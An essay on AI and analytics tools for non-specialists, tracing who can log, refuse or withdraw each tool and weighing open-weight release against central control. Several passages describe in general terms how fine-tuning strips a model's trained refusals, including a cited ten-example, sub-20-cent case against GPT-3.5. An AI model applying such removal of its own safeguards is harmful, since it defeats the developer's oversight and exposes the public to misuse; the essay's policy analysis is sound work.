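# AI and analytics tools for non-specialists, and what they mean for control over AI capability

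## The tools and who controls them

AI and analytics tools for non-specialists are ready-made software products that people can buy, rent or download to do work in which they have no professional training. A shop manager can use them to forecast sales, and a nurse who has never programmed can use them to write a program. Previously, both would have had to find a statistician or a programmer, or go without. Some of these products can also do things that developers and governments would rather not make available to everyone, such as breaking into computer systems, so the spread of ordinary office software now concerns people who study AI safety.

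Control over a capability means the power to see how people use it, limit that use, or take the capability away. Developers, employers and governments all want some of that power, for different reasons. They can exercise it only at a point of control, a place between developer and user where someone can refuse, record, limit or withdraw access. Where those points lie depends much more on whose computers run the tool than on how advanced the tool is.

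### From dashboards to assistants

The older tools of this kind are called self-service analytics, software that lets people without data training query, chart and model their organisation's data. Before it, office staff read reports that the IT department made. TechTarget's *Evolution of analytics marked by wider dissemination of data* places the change around the late 2000s and early 2010s, when dashboards brought charts to any computer user's desktop. Rick Sherman, a consultant with more than 30 years in the software industry, credits the companies Tableau and Qlik with the next wave of innovation and says Microsoft caught up later with its product Power BI. Staff could now filter and redraw a chart without filing a request, but they still had to know which chart to ask for.

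Later products required less of that knowledge from users. Tableau's *Your Guide to Agentic Analytics* (2025) divides the history into four stages: traditional reports, self-service, "augmented" analytics (machine learning that helps prepare data and spot trends), and analytics by AI agents. This neat progression deserves some suspicion because Tableau sells software for the last stage, and in practice one product combines several stages. TechTarget's *Democratizing AI in business* (updated April 2026) describes a field that has expanded beyond dashboards to copilots (assistants built into other software), agents and "vibe analytics", where business users have an AI write the code for an analysis. OpenAI's *Analyzing data with ChatGPT* (April 2026) says users can upload a spreadsheet and ask questions about it in plain language instead of building formulas, pivot tables or dashboards each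 time. ChatGPT is also available in a sidebar inside Excel and Google Sheets.

### Weights and hosted access

An AI model consists of a design, or architecture, and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains definitions of open-source software, describes weights as learned parameters that "overlay the model architecture to produce an output from a given input". Running the model requires the weights and a powerful enough computer, so people who lack either must get access through someone who has both.

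People who put questions to an AI model usually do so through hosted access. The developer, or a firm it has licensed, keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests to those servers through an app or an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that a company that keeps the weights closed can put content filters around the model and enforce rules on use, because it fully controls the points of access. This control does not guarantee that the model will behave well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, finds that attackers who try to get round safeguards still succeed at a high rate. Closed weights can also be stolen, although there was no confirmed public case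 as of December 2025.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on one's own data. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its contracts so that it drafts in the house style. Some hosts offer fine-tuning through their API, which lets customers shape the model's behaviour while the host keeps the weights. A user who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model without anyone else seeing, and can use fine-tuning to remove the refusals it was trained to give. Developers have tried to train models to resist this, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that users can undo the current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

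The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ranks the ways of releasing a model on a seven-step scale from closed to open. At the first step, outsiders cannot use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo. At the second, people can use it only through a particular app, as with the image generator Midjourney. At the third, other programs can send it requests (Anthropic's Claude 4), and at the fourth, customers can also fine-tune it through the host (OpenAI's GPT-5). At the fifth, anyone can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 or the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1. The last two steps add the training data and code. The move from the fourth step to the fifth matters more for control than all the others together, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are available for download.

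### One forecast, five tools

Suppose the manager of a grocery shop has three years of sales in a spreadsheet and needs to estimate sales for the next quarter. The manager has to separate any lasting trend from seasonal changes, and both from the effects of accidents such as a broken freezer.

A self-service dashboard mostly shows a manager organized data about the past. Power BI now includes Copilot, an assistant that takes typed questions. Microsoft's *Explore data with Copilot for Power BI* includes the example of asking for total sales by region last quarter. Copilot looks up the answer in the firm's semantic model, a prepared layer that defines terms like "sales" and "region" in the firm's data, and returns a chart or a summary. It can also calculate new values, so the manager might ask for last year's figure for the quarter, raised by this year's growth. Microsoft recommends the summaries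 for people who have "challenges with visual or data literacy".

The employer has control over such a dashboard, but Microsoft has more. In June 2026 Microsoft began to let a related product, the general office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, answer questions from Power BI reports. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot will now answer questions using your Power BI reports* notes that the feature respects the permissions already set on each report, and that it is on by default but administrators can turn it off. To do so, they have to know about it. Microsoft can remove a feature entirely. It is retiring Q&A, Power BI's older feature for plain-language questions, in December 2026 and recommends Copilot in its place.

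Automated model-building software does the forecasting itself. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells one such product, SageMaker Canvas. According to AWS's *Time Series Forecasts in Amazon SageMaker Canvas*, the manager needs a table with a date column, a column for the quantity to predict, and an identifier for each item. Extra columns can make the forecast more accurate. In AWS's example, price and air temperature help predict a grocery's ice cream sales. Canvas offers intervals from a minute to a year but not a quarter, so the manager would forecast three months separately and add them up. Canvas combines up to six built-in algorithms into a custom model for each item. Since the changes described in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Canvas announces new capabilities for time series forecasting models* (2024), users can also choose which algorithms to include and compare the candidates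 in a ranked list.

None of this requires code, but it does require judgement. Canvas fills gaps in the sales column with zeros by default. If the freezer was out of order for two weeks in July, the model may treat the missing sales as a lack of demand for ice cream that month. AWS warns against confusing items that nobody bought with items that were unavailable, and offers other ways to fill the gaps. A statistician would look for that setting, but the manager may never learn that it exists.

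With a chat assistant, the manager does not even pick an algorithm. According to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, the user uploads the file and says what they want to learn from it, and ChatGPT can then write a Python program, run it and show the resulting table or chart. The program runs without internet access, so the manager would have to supply any weather data. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT may choose a method that does not match the user's intent, and it asks users to review the code and assumptions before relying on a result. Users who came to the tool because they cannot read code will struggle to do this. In its April guide, OpenAI gives advice that is easier to follow. It recommends telling the assistant not to treat correlations as causes and checking a couple of key numbers by hand.

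OpenAI now has a copy of the shop's spreadsheet. Separate policies and the account's settings determine how long OpenAI keeps it and whether OpenAI may use it to improve its models. In a workplace account, administrators may also decide which other apps ChatGPT can connect to.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. An agent connected to the firm's accounts needs no spreadsheet. Taylor (2026), in *QuickBooks deepens partnerships with AI powerhouses*, reported on 6 August that the accounting software QuickBooks was moving beyond read-only access in Claude and ChatGPT. According to *QuickBooks Expands Connector in Claude and Plugin in ChatGPT*, an announcement by the software's maker, Intuit, users can now create, send and delete invoices in a conversation, set up recurring ones and look up what an employee earned last week. Intuit plans to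 add the ability to run payroll. The manager could have the assistant pull a year of invoices, project the next quarter and send reminders to customers with overdue invoices. A mistake can therefore reach a customer, whereas in the earlier tools it produces a wrong number on a screen.

Intuit promises that the firm's data stays within Intuit's systems, that it never trains foundation models (the large general-purpose models that other products build on), and that every action remains "reviewable and human-verified". The first promise is hard to take literally, because an answer about payroll in a Claude conversation has to contain payroll figures, and the conversation runs on Anthropic's service. OpenAI has announced that its models will help power some of Intuit's own agents, under Intuit's safeguards, for tasks that can include cash-flow forecasting. A manager who has never opened ChatGPT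 may therefore get a forecast from an OpenAI model without realising it.

### A model on the manager's own computer

The last route is to run a model on one's own computer, without a host. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, its first since 2019. OpenAI's *How to run gpt-oss locally with LM Studio* explains how to install LM Studio, a program for running models on Windows, macOS or Linux, then download the weights and load them. The smaller model suits a good consumer graphics card or a recent Mac, while the larger one works best with at least 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, which means a powerful workstation. Notebookcheck's *Your own ChatGPT, offline* offers to get readers started in ten minutes, with no internet connection and no data leaving the laptop.

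For the forecast alone, this is probably the least convenient choice, because a model by itself produces only text and the manager needs other software to run any code it writes. Privacy is a stronger reason to choose it. O'Reilly, the technical publisher, gives the examples of a financial company whose regulator may forbid sensitive data to leave the premises, and European developers for whom data-sovereignty laws make foreign cloud services awkward to use.

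The weights usually come from a model hub, a website that stores models and distributes them to the public. The largest is Hugging Face, which appears in most download instructions and hosts more than two million models and 1.5 million datasets, according to its *Hub documentation*. A hub's staff have some control because they can set terms of use and remove a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards removal as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, though a determined person can still find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. Existing copies also make flaws harder to fix. A company that hosts a model for its users can fix a flaw for all of them at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people install it.

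Most of these models are not open source, though people often call them that. Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open-source AI system must leave everyone free to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Its makers must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They must describe all the data but need not publish all of it, since some may be impossible to share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a stricter "fully open" category, which requires the data itself. Meta's Llama models meet neither standard, because Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and withholds the training code. Nor does any model whose licence forbids particular uses, even for good reasons.

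The distinction matters to researchers who want to know why a model behaves as it does, and to anyone who hopes to rebuild one. It matters much less to anyone trying to stop misuse, because someone with only the weights can run the model, alter it and pass it on.

### Who holds which power

Vendors document some of the powers over these tools, such as the switch Microsoft gives administrators. Other powers follow from where the software runs. A company that processes a request on its own servers can log it, whether or not it does. "The employer" means whoever administers the firm's accounts and computers, who in a small shop may also be the manager.

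| Power | Dashboard (Power BI with Copilot) | Automated model-building (SageMaker Canvas) | Chat assistant (ChatGPT) | Agent in the accounts (QuickBooks in Claude or ChatGPT) | Open-weight model on own computer (gpt-oss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the weights | Microsoft or its model supplier | AWS hosts the model trained on the shop's data | OpenAI | Anthropic or OpenAI | The manager, and everyone else with a copy |
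| Receives the data | Microsoft; colleagues with permission | AWS | OpenAI; any connected app | Intuit; Anthropic or OpenAI, for whatever enters the conversation | Nobody outside the computer |
| Can refuse a request | Microsoft; the employer, through permissions | AWS, by closing the account; the employer | OpenAI; the employer, in part | Intuit; Anthropic or OpenAI; the employer | No outside company; the model's trained refusals last until someone removes them |
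| Can keep a record | Microsoft; the employer | AWS; the employer | OpenAI; the employer, on some accounts | Intuit; Anthropic or OpenAI | The manager; the employer, if it monitors the computer |
| Can change the safeguards | Microsoft; the employer, within Microsoft's settings | AWS; the employer, within AWS's settings | OpenAI | Intuit for the connection; Anthropic or OpenAI for the model | Anyone with a copy |
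| Can withdraw the tool | Microsoft; the employer | AWS; the employer | OpenAI; the employer, on its own accounts | Intuit; Anthropic or OpenAI; the employer | Nobody, for copies already downloaded; a hub can stop new downloads from its site; the employer can lock its own computers |

More parties have some control over the agent than over any of the other tools, and any one of them can stop its work. That doesn't make it the best supervised, because Intuit sees the accounts while Anthropic sees the conversation, and each may assume the other is watching for trouble. Only the employer can control use of the local model, and only because it owns the laptop. It loses that control if an employee does the same work at home on a personal computer.

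Users can also substitute one route for another. If OpenAI refuses a request, the user can try another host or a downloaded model, so the refusal matters only to the extent that those alternatives are worse, more expensive or harder to use. This hardly matters for a sales forecast, which nobody wants to prevent. But people can use the same five routes to ask for a flaw in a bank's software or a fake nude made from a stranger's photograph, and the powers in the table belong to the same parties whatever the request. Which points of control still work when a capability reaches millions of people through several routes at once?

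## Arguments for wide access and for central control

AI companies often say that they are democratising AI, which makes restricting it sound undemocratic. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) finds that companies use the phrase for four different aims. Democratising the use of AI means making it cheap and easy enough for a wide range of people to use. Democratising its development means letting more people help to build AI systems, and the paper counts no-code products such as Amazon's SageMaker Canvas as a contribution. Democratising profits means sharing out the money that AI earns. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a company would bind itself to donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a substantial fraction of the world's economic output, such as 1%. Democratising governance means giving people affected by AI some influence over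 how companies build, release and use it.

Only governance gives people a say in decisions, and the other three do not guarantee it. A tool that answers plain-language questions, such as Power BI's Q&A feature, is highly democratic in use, but Microsoft can retire it without its users' consent. Even if every shop manager in the world relied on ChatGPT for sales forecasts, OpenAI alone would still decide what ChatGPT costs, which requests it refuses and when to replace its underlying model.

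Anyone who downloads a model's weights can change their copy, but they have no say in whether the developer should have published the weights. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion, objected to having "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues point out that he was defending his company's decision to publish its models and did not discuss who should make such decisions. Stability AI, which was also unelected, made that decision itself.

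If people could vote on access to AI, they might vote to restrict it, as democracies already do with certain medicines. The paper therefore ranks governance above the other three aims, and it suggests that people who only mean "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility". That distinction seems right, but it leaves open who would vote. A model published in one country can be used in all of them, while an elected government can bind only the people within its borders. An assembly of people chosen by lot and advised by experts is one of the paper's answers, and Meta has run something close to a global one. But a company that sets up an assembly voluntarily can ignore it, so the proposal works only if someone has the power to enforce the result.

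### How a capability spreads

Even a company that keeps its weights private has no lasting monopoly, because others learn to build the same thing for less. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) offer a simple model of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A developer spends *i* dollars on training compute, which buys *h*(*i*) operations on current hardware. Current algorithms turn those operations into performance, *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)). Engineers keep improving chips and algorithms, so the same *i* buys a higher *p* each year.

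Reaching a given level of performance therefore takes less money over time, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys better performance over time, which they call the performance effect. Both ideas come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which made the same argument about training data.

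How fast training costs fall depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation available per dollar doubled about every two years, while better image-recognition algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Together, these imply that the cost fell about 3.6-fold a year. The price of training one standard image classifier fell at a similar rate, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. For language models, the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 to match OpenAI's GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 cost, which would be a fall of a little over threefold a year.

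A threefold fall in cost each year is thus a reasonable rate for an illustration. At that rate, a capability that initially cost $100 million to create would cost $100 million divided by 3<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years.

| Years since the capability first appeared | Cost of reaching it | What a $100 million budget buys, at year-0 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $300 million |
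| 2 | $11 million | $900 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $2.7 billion |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $8.1 billion |

A small company could afford the capability by the fourth year, while a hobbyist with $10,000 would have to wait more than eight years. By the fourth year, the developer that had it first would have more advanced capabilities, because an unchanged budget would then buy what would have cost $8.1 billion at the start. The best-funded developers therefore tend to encounter new capabilities, including dangerous ones, before everyone else does.

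Their lead may be larger or smaller than this. AI companies have increased their budgets, which widens the gap. Pilz and colleagues cite a thirtyfold rise in investment between 2013 and 2021. But accuracy on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improves them and latecomers catch up. Sales forecasts probably have a ceiling too, because models cannot predict events such as a freezer breaking down.

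The simple version of the model also assumes that everyone trains their own AI. Hardly any non-specialists do; most use a hosted service or download weights that someone else trained. If a developer publishes the weights in year 1, the capability costs only as much as a computer that can run it, and the remaining rows of the table no longer apply. For ordinary users, the pace of diffusion depends largely on the capable developer most willing to publish its weights.

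### The case for restriction

People who want developers to keep the weights of dangerous models private point out that a developer can't recall published weights or stop strangers from training away a model's refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for ordinary purposes, and standard tests often missed the change. A law firm that trains a downloaded model on its own contracts could, without knowing it, make the model more willing to give information about poisons.

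Wide access also gives AI tools to the rare person who wants to do enormous harm. Suppose ten million people download a model and one in a million of them, or ten people, want to cause mass deaths. If the model raises each one's chance of success by one percentage point, the release causes 0.1 such attacks on average, a harm that far outweighs the benefit of better spreadsheets. If it doesn't raise their chances at all, keeping it private protects nobody from them. It matters little how honest the other users are. The case for restricting access depends on uplift, meaning how much better those ten people would do with the model than with the other means available to them, and uplift can't be determined by argument alone.

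The public can still benefit from a tool that few people are allowed to use. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI system for discovering drugs, which chemists could also use to find new toxins. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from running it, and a small group of vetted researchers could use it and make the resulting medicines available to everyone. A general-purpose assistant is a harder case, because the same product forecasts sales, writes programs and answers chemistry questions, and millions of people have good reason to use it.

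Critics reply that safety training can be removed from closed models too. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, describes an experiment in which researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with ten training examples and less than 20 cents. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, accepts that closed models have this weakness but calls the removal "far cheaper and irreversible when weights are public". The cited sums hardly support "cheaper", since its own example for a large version of Meta's Llama 2 cost up to $200. "Irreversible" is the stronger point, because the developer of a closed model can still shut the account and repair the service, though how much that helps depends on how quickly it notices the problem.

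One developer's restraint also does not bind others. Google researchers once published a method for making an image generator imitate a particular subject or style, but withheld the code for fear of misuse. Seger and colleagues report that one person got the method working on Stable Diffusion within 11 days and then released it for free. Özcan and colleagues raise the same concern about whole models, since one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes its equivalent after hardly any testing. A policy of keeping weights private therefore needs nearly every capable developer to take part, whatever country it is in.

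### Restriction as a way of buying time

Restricting a capability can delay its spread even if it will spread in the end. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, takes this view in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She rejects the idea that governments should try to keep advanced AI out of dangerous hands indefinitely, and thinks it more realistic and less authoritarian to make good use of what she calls adaptation buffers. *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes a buffer as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and the point when it becomes widely accessible. Pilz and colleagues call much the same thing the critical period. A plainer name is the preparation window, since defenders can use this time to prepare while access is still restricted.

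Defenders can do a lot before a capability spreads if they know it is coming. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion, and recommends it because limiting diffusion gets harder as the number of developers grows. For example, if a developer finds that its new model can discover security flaws in common software, it can tell the government and use the model to find and repair the flaws before anyone else has a model as good. For biological weapons, Pilz and colleagues suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment, since an attacker needs materials as well as knowledge. The performance effect also helps, because when a capability becomes cheap, the leading developers have stronger models to use for defence.

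This works only where defence is possible. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very good protein-prediction model may fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a worse model. Defenders may also start late, because developers sometimes discover what their models can do only after the public has them. A warning also does not help a hospital that cannot afford to replace its old computers.

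Estimates of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones vary, but several are under a year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the lag at about six months. He is fairly relaxed about it because well-behaved closed models would have that time to warn people and prepare for a dangerous open one. Assuming that closed models will be well behaved is a big assumption, since he also says that nobody yet knows how to align AI, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Even if the assumption holds, six months is probably enough to repair a web browser but not to rebuild a country's public-health system. Judging whether the lag is long enough also requires measuring how long each defence takes, which people who quote the lag tend to leave out.

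### The marginal-risk test

Defenders of openness say that much of this debate blames open models for dangers that existed without them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes assessing marginal risk instead, meaning the risk a release adds to what existing tools and information allow. It sets out a six-step test and applies it to the use of AI to find flaws in software. Its 25 authors include people from Meta and Hugging Face, which distribute open weights, but also many academics with no such interest.

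1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is a lone hacker, a small group or a state searching for flaws to exploit.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Attackers already have "fuzzers", programs that feed odd inputs to software until it breaks, and free kits such as Metasploit.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, and many pay outsiders who report flaws.
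4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 the authors knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used one to automate this work. They also doubted that a closed model's host could reliably tell an attacker's search for flaws from a defender's.
5. Ask how easily defenders could meet the added risk. Language models had already helped a widely used fuzzer to cover more code, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
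6. State the assumptions. The conclusion holds only if defenders keep the better tools and actually use them, and if improved models do not tip the balance sharply towards attack.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. But for faked sexual images of real people, they found that open models added considerable risk and that defence looked hard, so the test does not always favour release. When they applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse, covering threats from scam emails to biological weapons, they found six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it does not show on its own that open models have made anything worse.

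The result for software flaws applies to the models of early 2024 and, according to the paper, could change as models improve. The choice of baseline is a deeper problem. If each release only has to be little worse than what is already available, each one raises the level of risk allowed for the next. Ten releases that each add 10% to a risk leave it at 2.6 times its original size, even if none of them looked alarming alone. The remedy is to also compare each release with a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with a search engine before any of these models existed.

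Kapoor and colleagues list other limits of their test. It does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model. It also depends on data and cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. Two years later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still called it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

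### Resilience or non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the marginal-risk paper, have since argued that governments should put reducing the damage from misuse (resilience) before keeping a capability from spreading (non-proliferation), as treaties try to do with nuclear weapons. For example, a bank that requires two people to approve a large transfer is more resilient against a cloned voice on the telephone, whichever company's model cloned it.

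The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says that nuclear non-proliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Governments could at least partly enforce it because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is physically hard to obtain. AI model weights, by contrast, are a file, and Gomes compares them to strong encryption. The United States tried to keep encryption from spreading abroad in the 1990s but failed because anyone could copy the code.

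The analogy with uranium holds in part, because training a leading model requires enormous numbers of specialised chips that very few companies can design or make. Governments might use the chips to see who is training what, but they could not use them to recall a file that is already on a million computers. The analogy therefore supports the argument for a preparation window better than the argument for a permanent barrier.

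The argument for resilience is weak where attack is much easier than defence. A bank can require a second signature to guard against fraud, but nobody has a comparably cheap precaution against an engineered virus. The argument depends on society being able to strengthen its defences about as fast as the models improve, which could easily be true for fraud but not for pandemics.

Defenders also need good tools. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), open weights let security teams adapt a model and run it on their own machines when they look for flaws or respond to an attack, without relying on a few closed providers. A company responding to a break-in may not want to send the details to an outside service, or the service may refuse to discuss malicious code. Restricting access is meant to give defenders time, but it can slow them down in such cases. How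 often this happens depends on what access defenders have, and a developer could reduce the problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version of its model.

### Who holds the strongest systems

Many supporters of openness are concerned mainly with power. If a handful of companies run the models on which schools, newspapers and government offices depend, those companies decide what the models will discuss. Kapoor and colleagues argue that closed developers impose a single view of acceptable behaviour on everyone, whereas people who have a model's weights can choose differently. They also worry about monoculture, in which many products share one model and therefore its faults. The Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws caused such broad damage because so many computers depended on the same few designs.

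Computing power for AI is concentrated in a few countries. Gomes reports a count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offered the graphics processors that AI requires. By another estimate he cites, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters and China about 15%. A ministry in most other countries can either send its citizens' data abroad or run a smaller downloaded model at home. Microsoft, which sells computing power for running open models, published an open letter (2026) that makes a patriotic version of the argument, promising Americans greater control over the technology they rely on.

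Language coverage is the clearest example of the benefit of wide access. Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 volunteers over a year to build BLOOM, an open model that works in 46 languages, some of which a commercial developer might never have supported.

Yet open weights redistribute less power than their supporters suggest. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computation used to train the Llama 2 models cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices, and concede that open models are unlikely to reduce the power of the few firms that supply chips and computing. Users can keep the Llama models they have downloaded, but Meta decides whether to release another version. Under the performance effect, publishing last year's model also does not stop the richest developers from having a better one this year. Openness can check power only if the best downloadable model stays close enough to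 the best private one to compete with it.

Open release also gives the capability to people its supporters would not have chosen, and a licence does little to stop a military from using it. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people in the Chinese military had used Meta's models, although Meta's licence prohibited this.

Governments could hold central control instead of companies, but this again raises the question of who checks the controller. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, accepts that governments will probably have to review new models in some way. It warns that a review with unknown standards and doubtful legal authority may reward a company's good relations with officials as much as its safety work. A review before public release would also, it says, miss what companies do internally with their most capable models. Someone who fears concentrated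 power therefore has reason to want published rules and a right of appeal, which are compatible with keeping some model weights private. The case for openness as the remedy depends on the belief that such checks would fail.

### Whether restriction pushes use out of sight

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to AI models can defeat its own purpose. If people cannot get a good model legally and under some supervision, he expects them to turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or providers abroad, and the same activity continues where nobody can audit it. He does not claim this always happens. He grants that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities, but argues that the gain may disappear unless people have a supervised alternative.

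His evidence comes mostly from neighbouring subjects. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders said that their organisations had evidence, or suspected, that staff were using public AI tools against the rules. This shows that staff get around workplace bans, but the "public" tools presumably include ChatGPT, where OpenAI can still keep a log even if the employer sees nothing. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips, but that case concerns export controls on hardware and doesn't show how many more chips would have crossed the border without the controls. Supporting the paradox would require evidence that restricting a model moved enough people to unsupervised tools to outweigh those who gave up. A shop manager whose chatbot refuses to help with a sales forecast will certainly look elsewhere,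 but someone idly curious about nerve agents may not.

Gomes proposes leaving the model weights open and controlling the chips centrally. In one design, each chip would have a tamper-proof enclosure and a small processor that checks whether its owner is following agreed rules. An international body would oversee the scheme. Gomes recognises that a government could use such chips to shut down computing it dislikes, so he would require several parties to agree before anyone could trigger a restriction, as with the locks on nuclear weapons.

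Older chips would keep working for years without any such check. A more basic problem is that Gomes's first rule, which would log training runs above a threshold of computing power, would apparently miss people who strip out a model's refusals, because doing so takes a negligible amount of computing power. Gomes makes the same criticism of European law, which also relies on such thresholds.

### Release in tiers

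Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argue against treating "open" and "closed" as the only choices. They propose that each model's openness should depend on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety, and that developers should publish the weights of advanced models only with credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. This proposal applies tiers to models, unlike tiered access, in which a developer keeps the weights and gives vetted users stronger capabilities.

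One advantage of setting different rules for different models is that harmless ones can be spared. Among the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times as large as others. Size is an imperfect guide to danger, but a rule strict enough for the largest models would be far too strict for a small one that sorts a shop's emails.

The proposal also shifts the burden of proof. Under the marginal-risk test, a critic who wants to restrict a model has to show that it adds risk. Özcan and colleagues put the burden on the developer and argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts that in 2024 the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended building the capacity to monitor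 them and act later. Acting later is of limited use once weights are public. A developer that waits can still publish next year, although people who need the model this year have to go without. This asymmetry favours waiting when the possible harm is very large, but not for most models, because their possible harm is small and their benefits are immediate.

The tiers need someone to do the testing and someone to enforce them. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding which models are safe to publish. They note that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Developers who are careful about safety may also lose customers to careless competitors.

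Testing is difficult even for an honest tester, because a determined user will modify the model after release. The tester has to fine-tune the model as an attacker would and check which dangerous capabilities return. Fine-tuning can restore less if the model never learned the dangerous material, and a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that removing harmful topics from the training data resists misuse better than adding refusals afterwards. The same update describes the protections for open-weight models as immature overall. A developer can demonstrate safety in the sense the proposal requires only if tests before release can predict what other people will manage to do with the weights afterwards.

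## Surveys and usage counts

The effect of restricting these tools depends on how many people already use them, and on whether they do so through a company that can refuse them access or on their own computers. Nobody has a full count of either group. Developers announce how many users they have, agencies and researchers run surveys, and model hubs record downloads. The results differ so widely that people can cite them to support almost any position, so it matters what each figure measures.

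OpenAI has claimed more than 900 million weekly active users for ChatGPT and over 50 million subscribers. CTV News dates the 900 million figure to late February 2026 and reports that OpenAI later said its models had reached more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses. In September OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion, which would be about one person in seven worldwide if nobody had two accounts. All these figures come from OpenAI, which did not define "active" when it announced the one billion. Even if they are much too high, several hundred million people send their requests to one company's servers, where it can log or refuse them. The totals don't show what those people ask for or what training they have.

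### Firms and workers

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks like drafting emails. It now asks about AI used "in any business function". The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms said yes from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. By July the figure was 22%.

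The old question produced much lower figures. According to a note from the Federal Reserve (2026), around 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and about that share were using it at the end of June. The jump in late 2025 on a chart that joins the two series is therefore partly due to the new wording. Adoption was already growing before the wording changed. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, finds that the rate rose by 68% in the year to September 2025.

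AI use varies widely by firm size and sector. In the spring of 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. The rate was about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail, so a grocery shop manager who forecasts sales with an AI tool is still unusual. All these estimates depend on the minority of firms that reply. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a longer set of AI questions that the Bureau added to the survey for a few months from November 2025. About 117,000 businesses responded, only around 10% of those asked.

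The share of firms that use AI can also differ widely from the share of workers those firms employ. Suppose a town has nine shops with five employees each and one supermarket with 455. If only the supermarket uses AI, 10% of the town's firms use it, but that one firm employs 91% of the town's workers. The gap is smaller in the national data. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when each firm is weighted by its number of employees.

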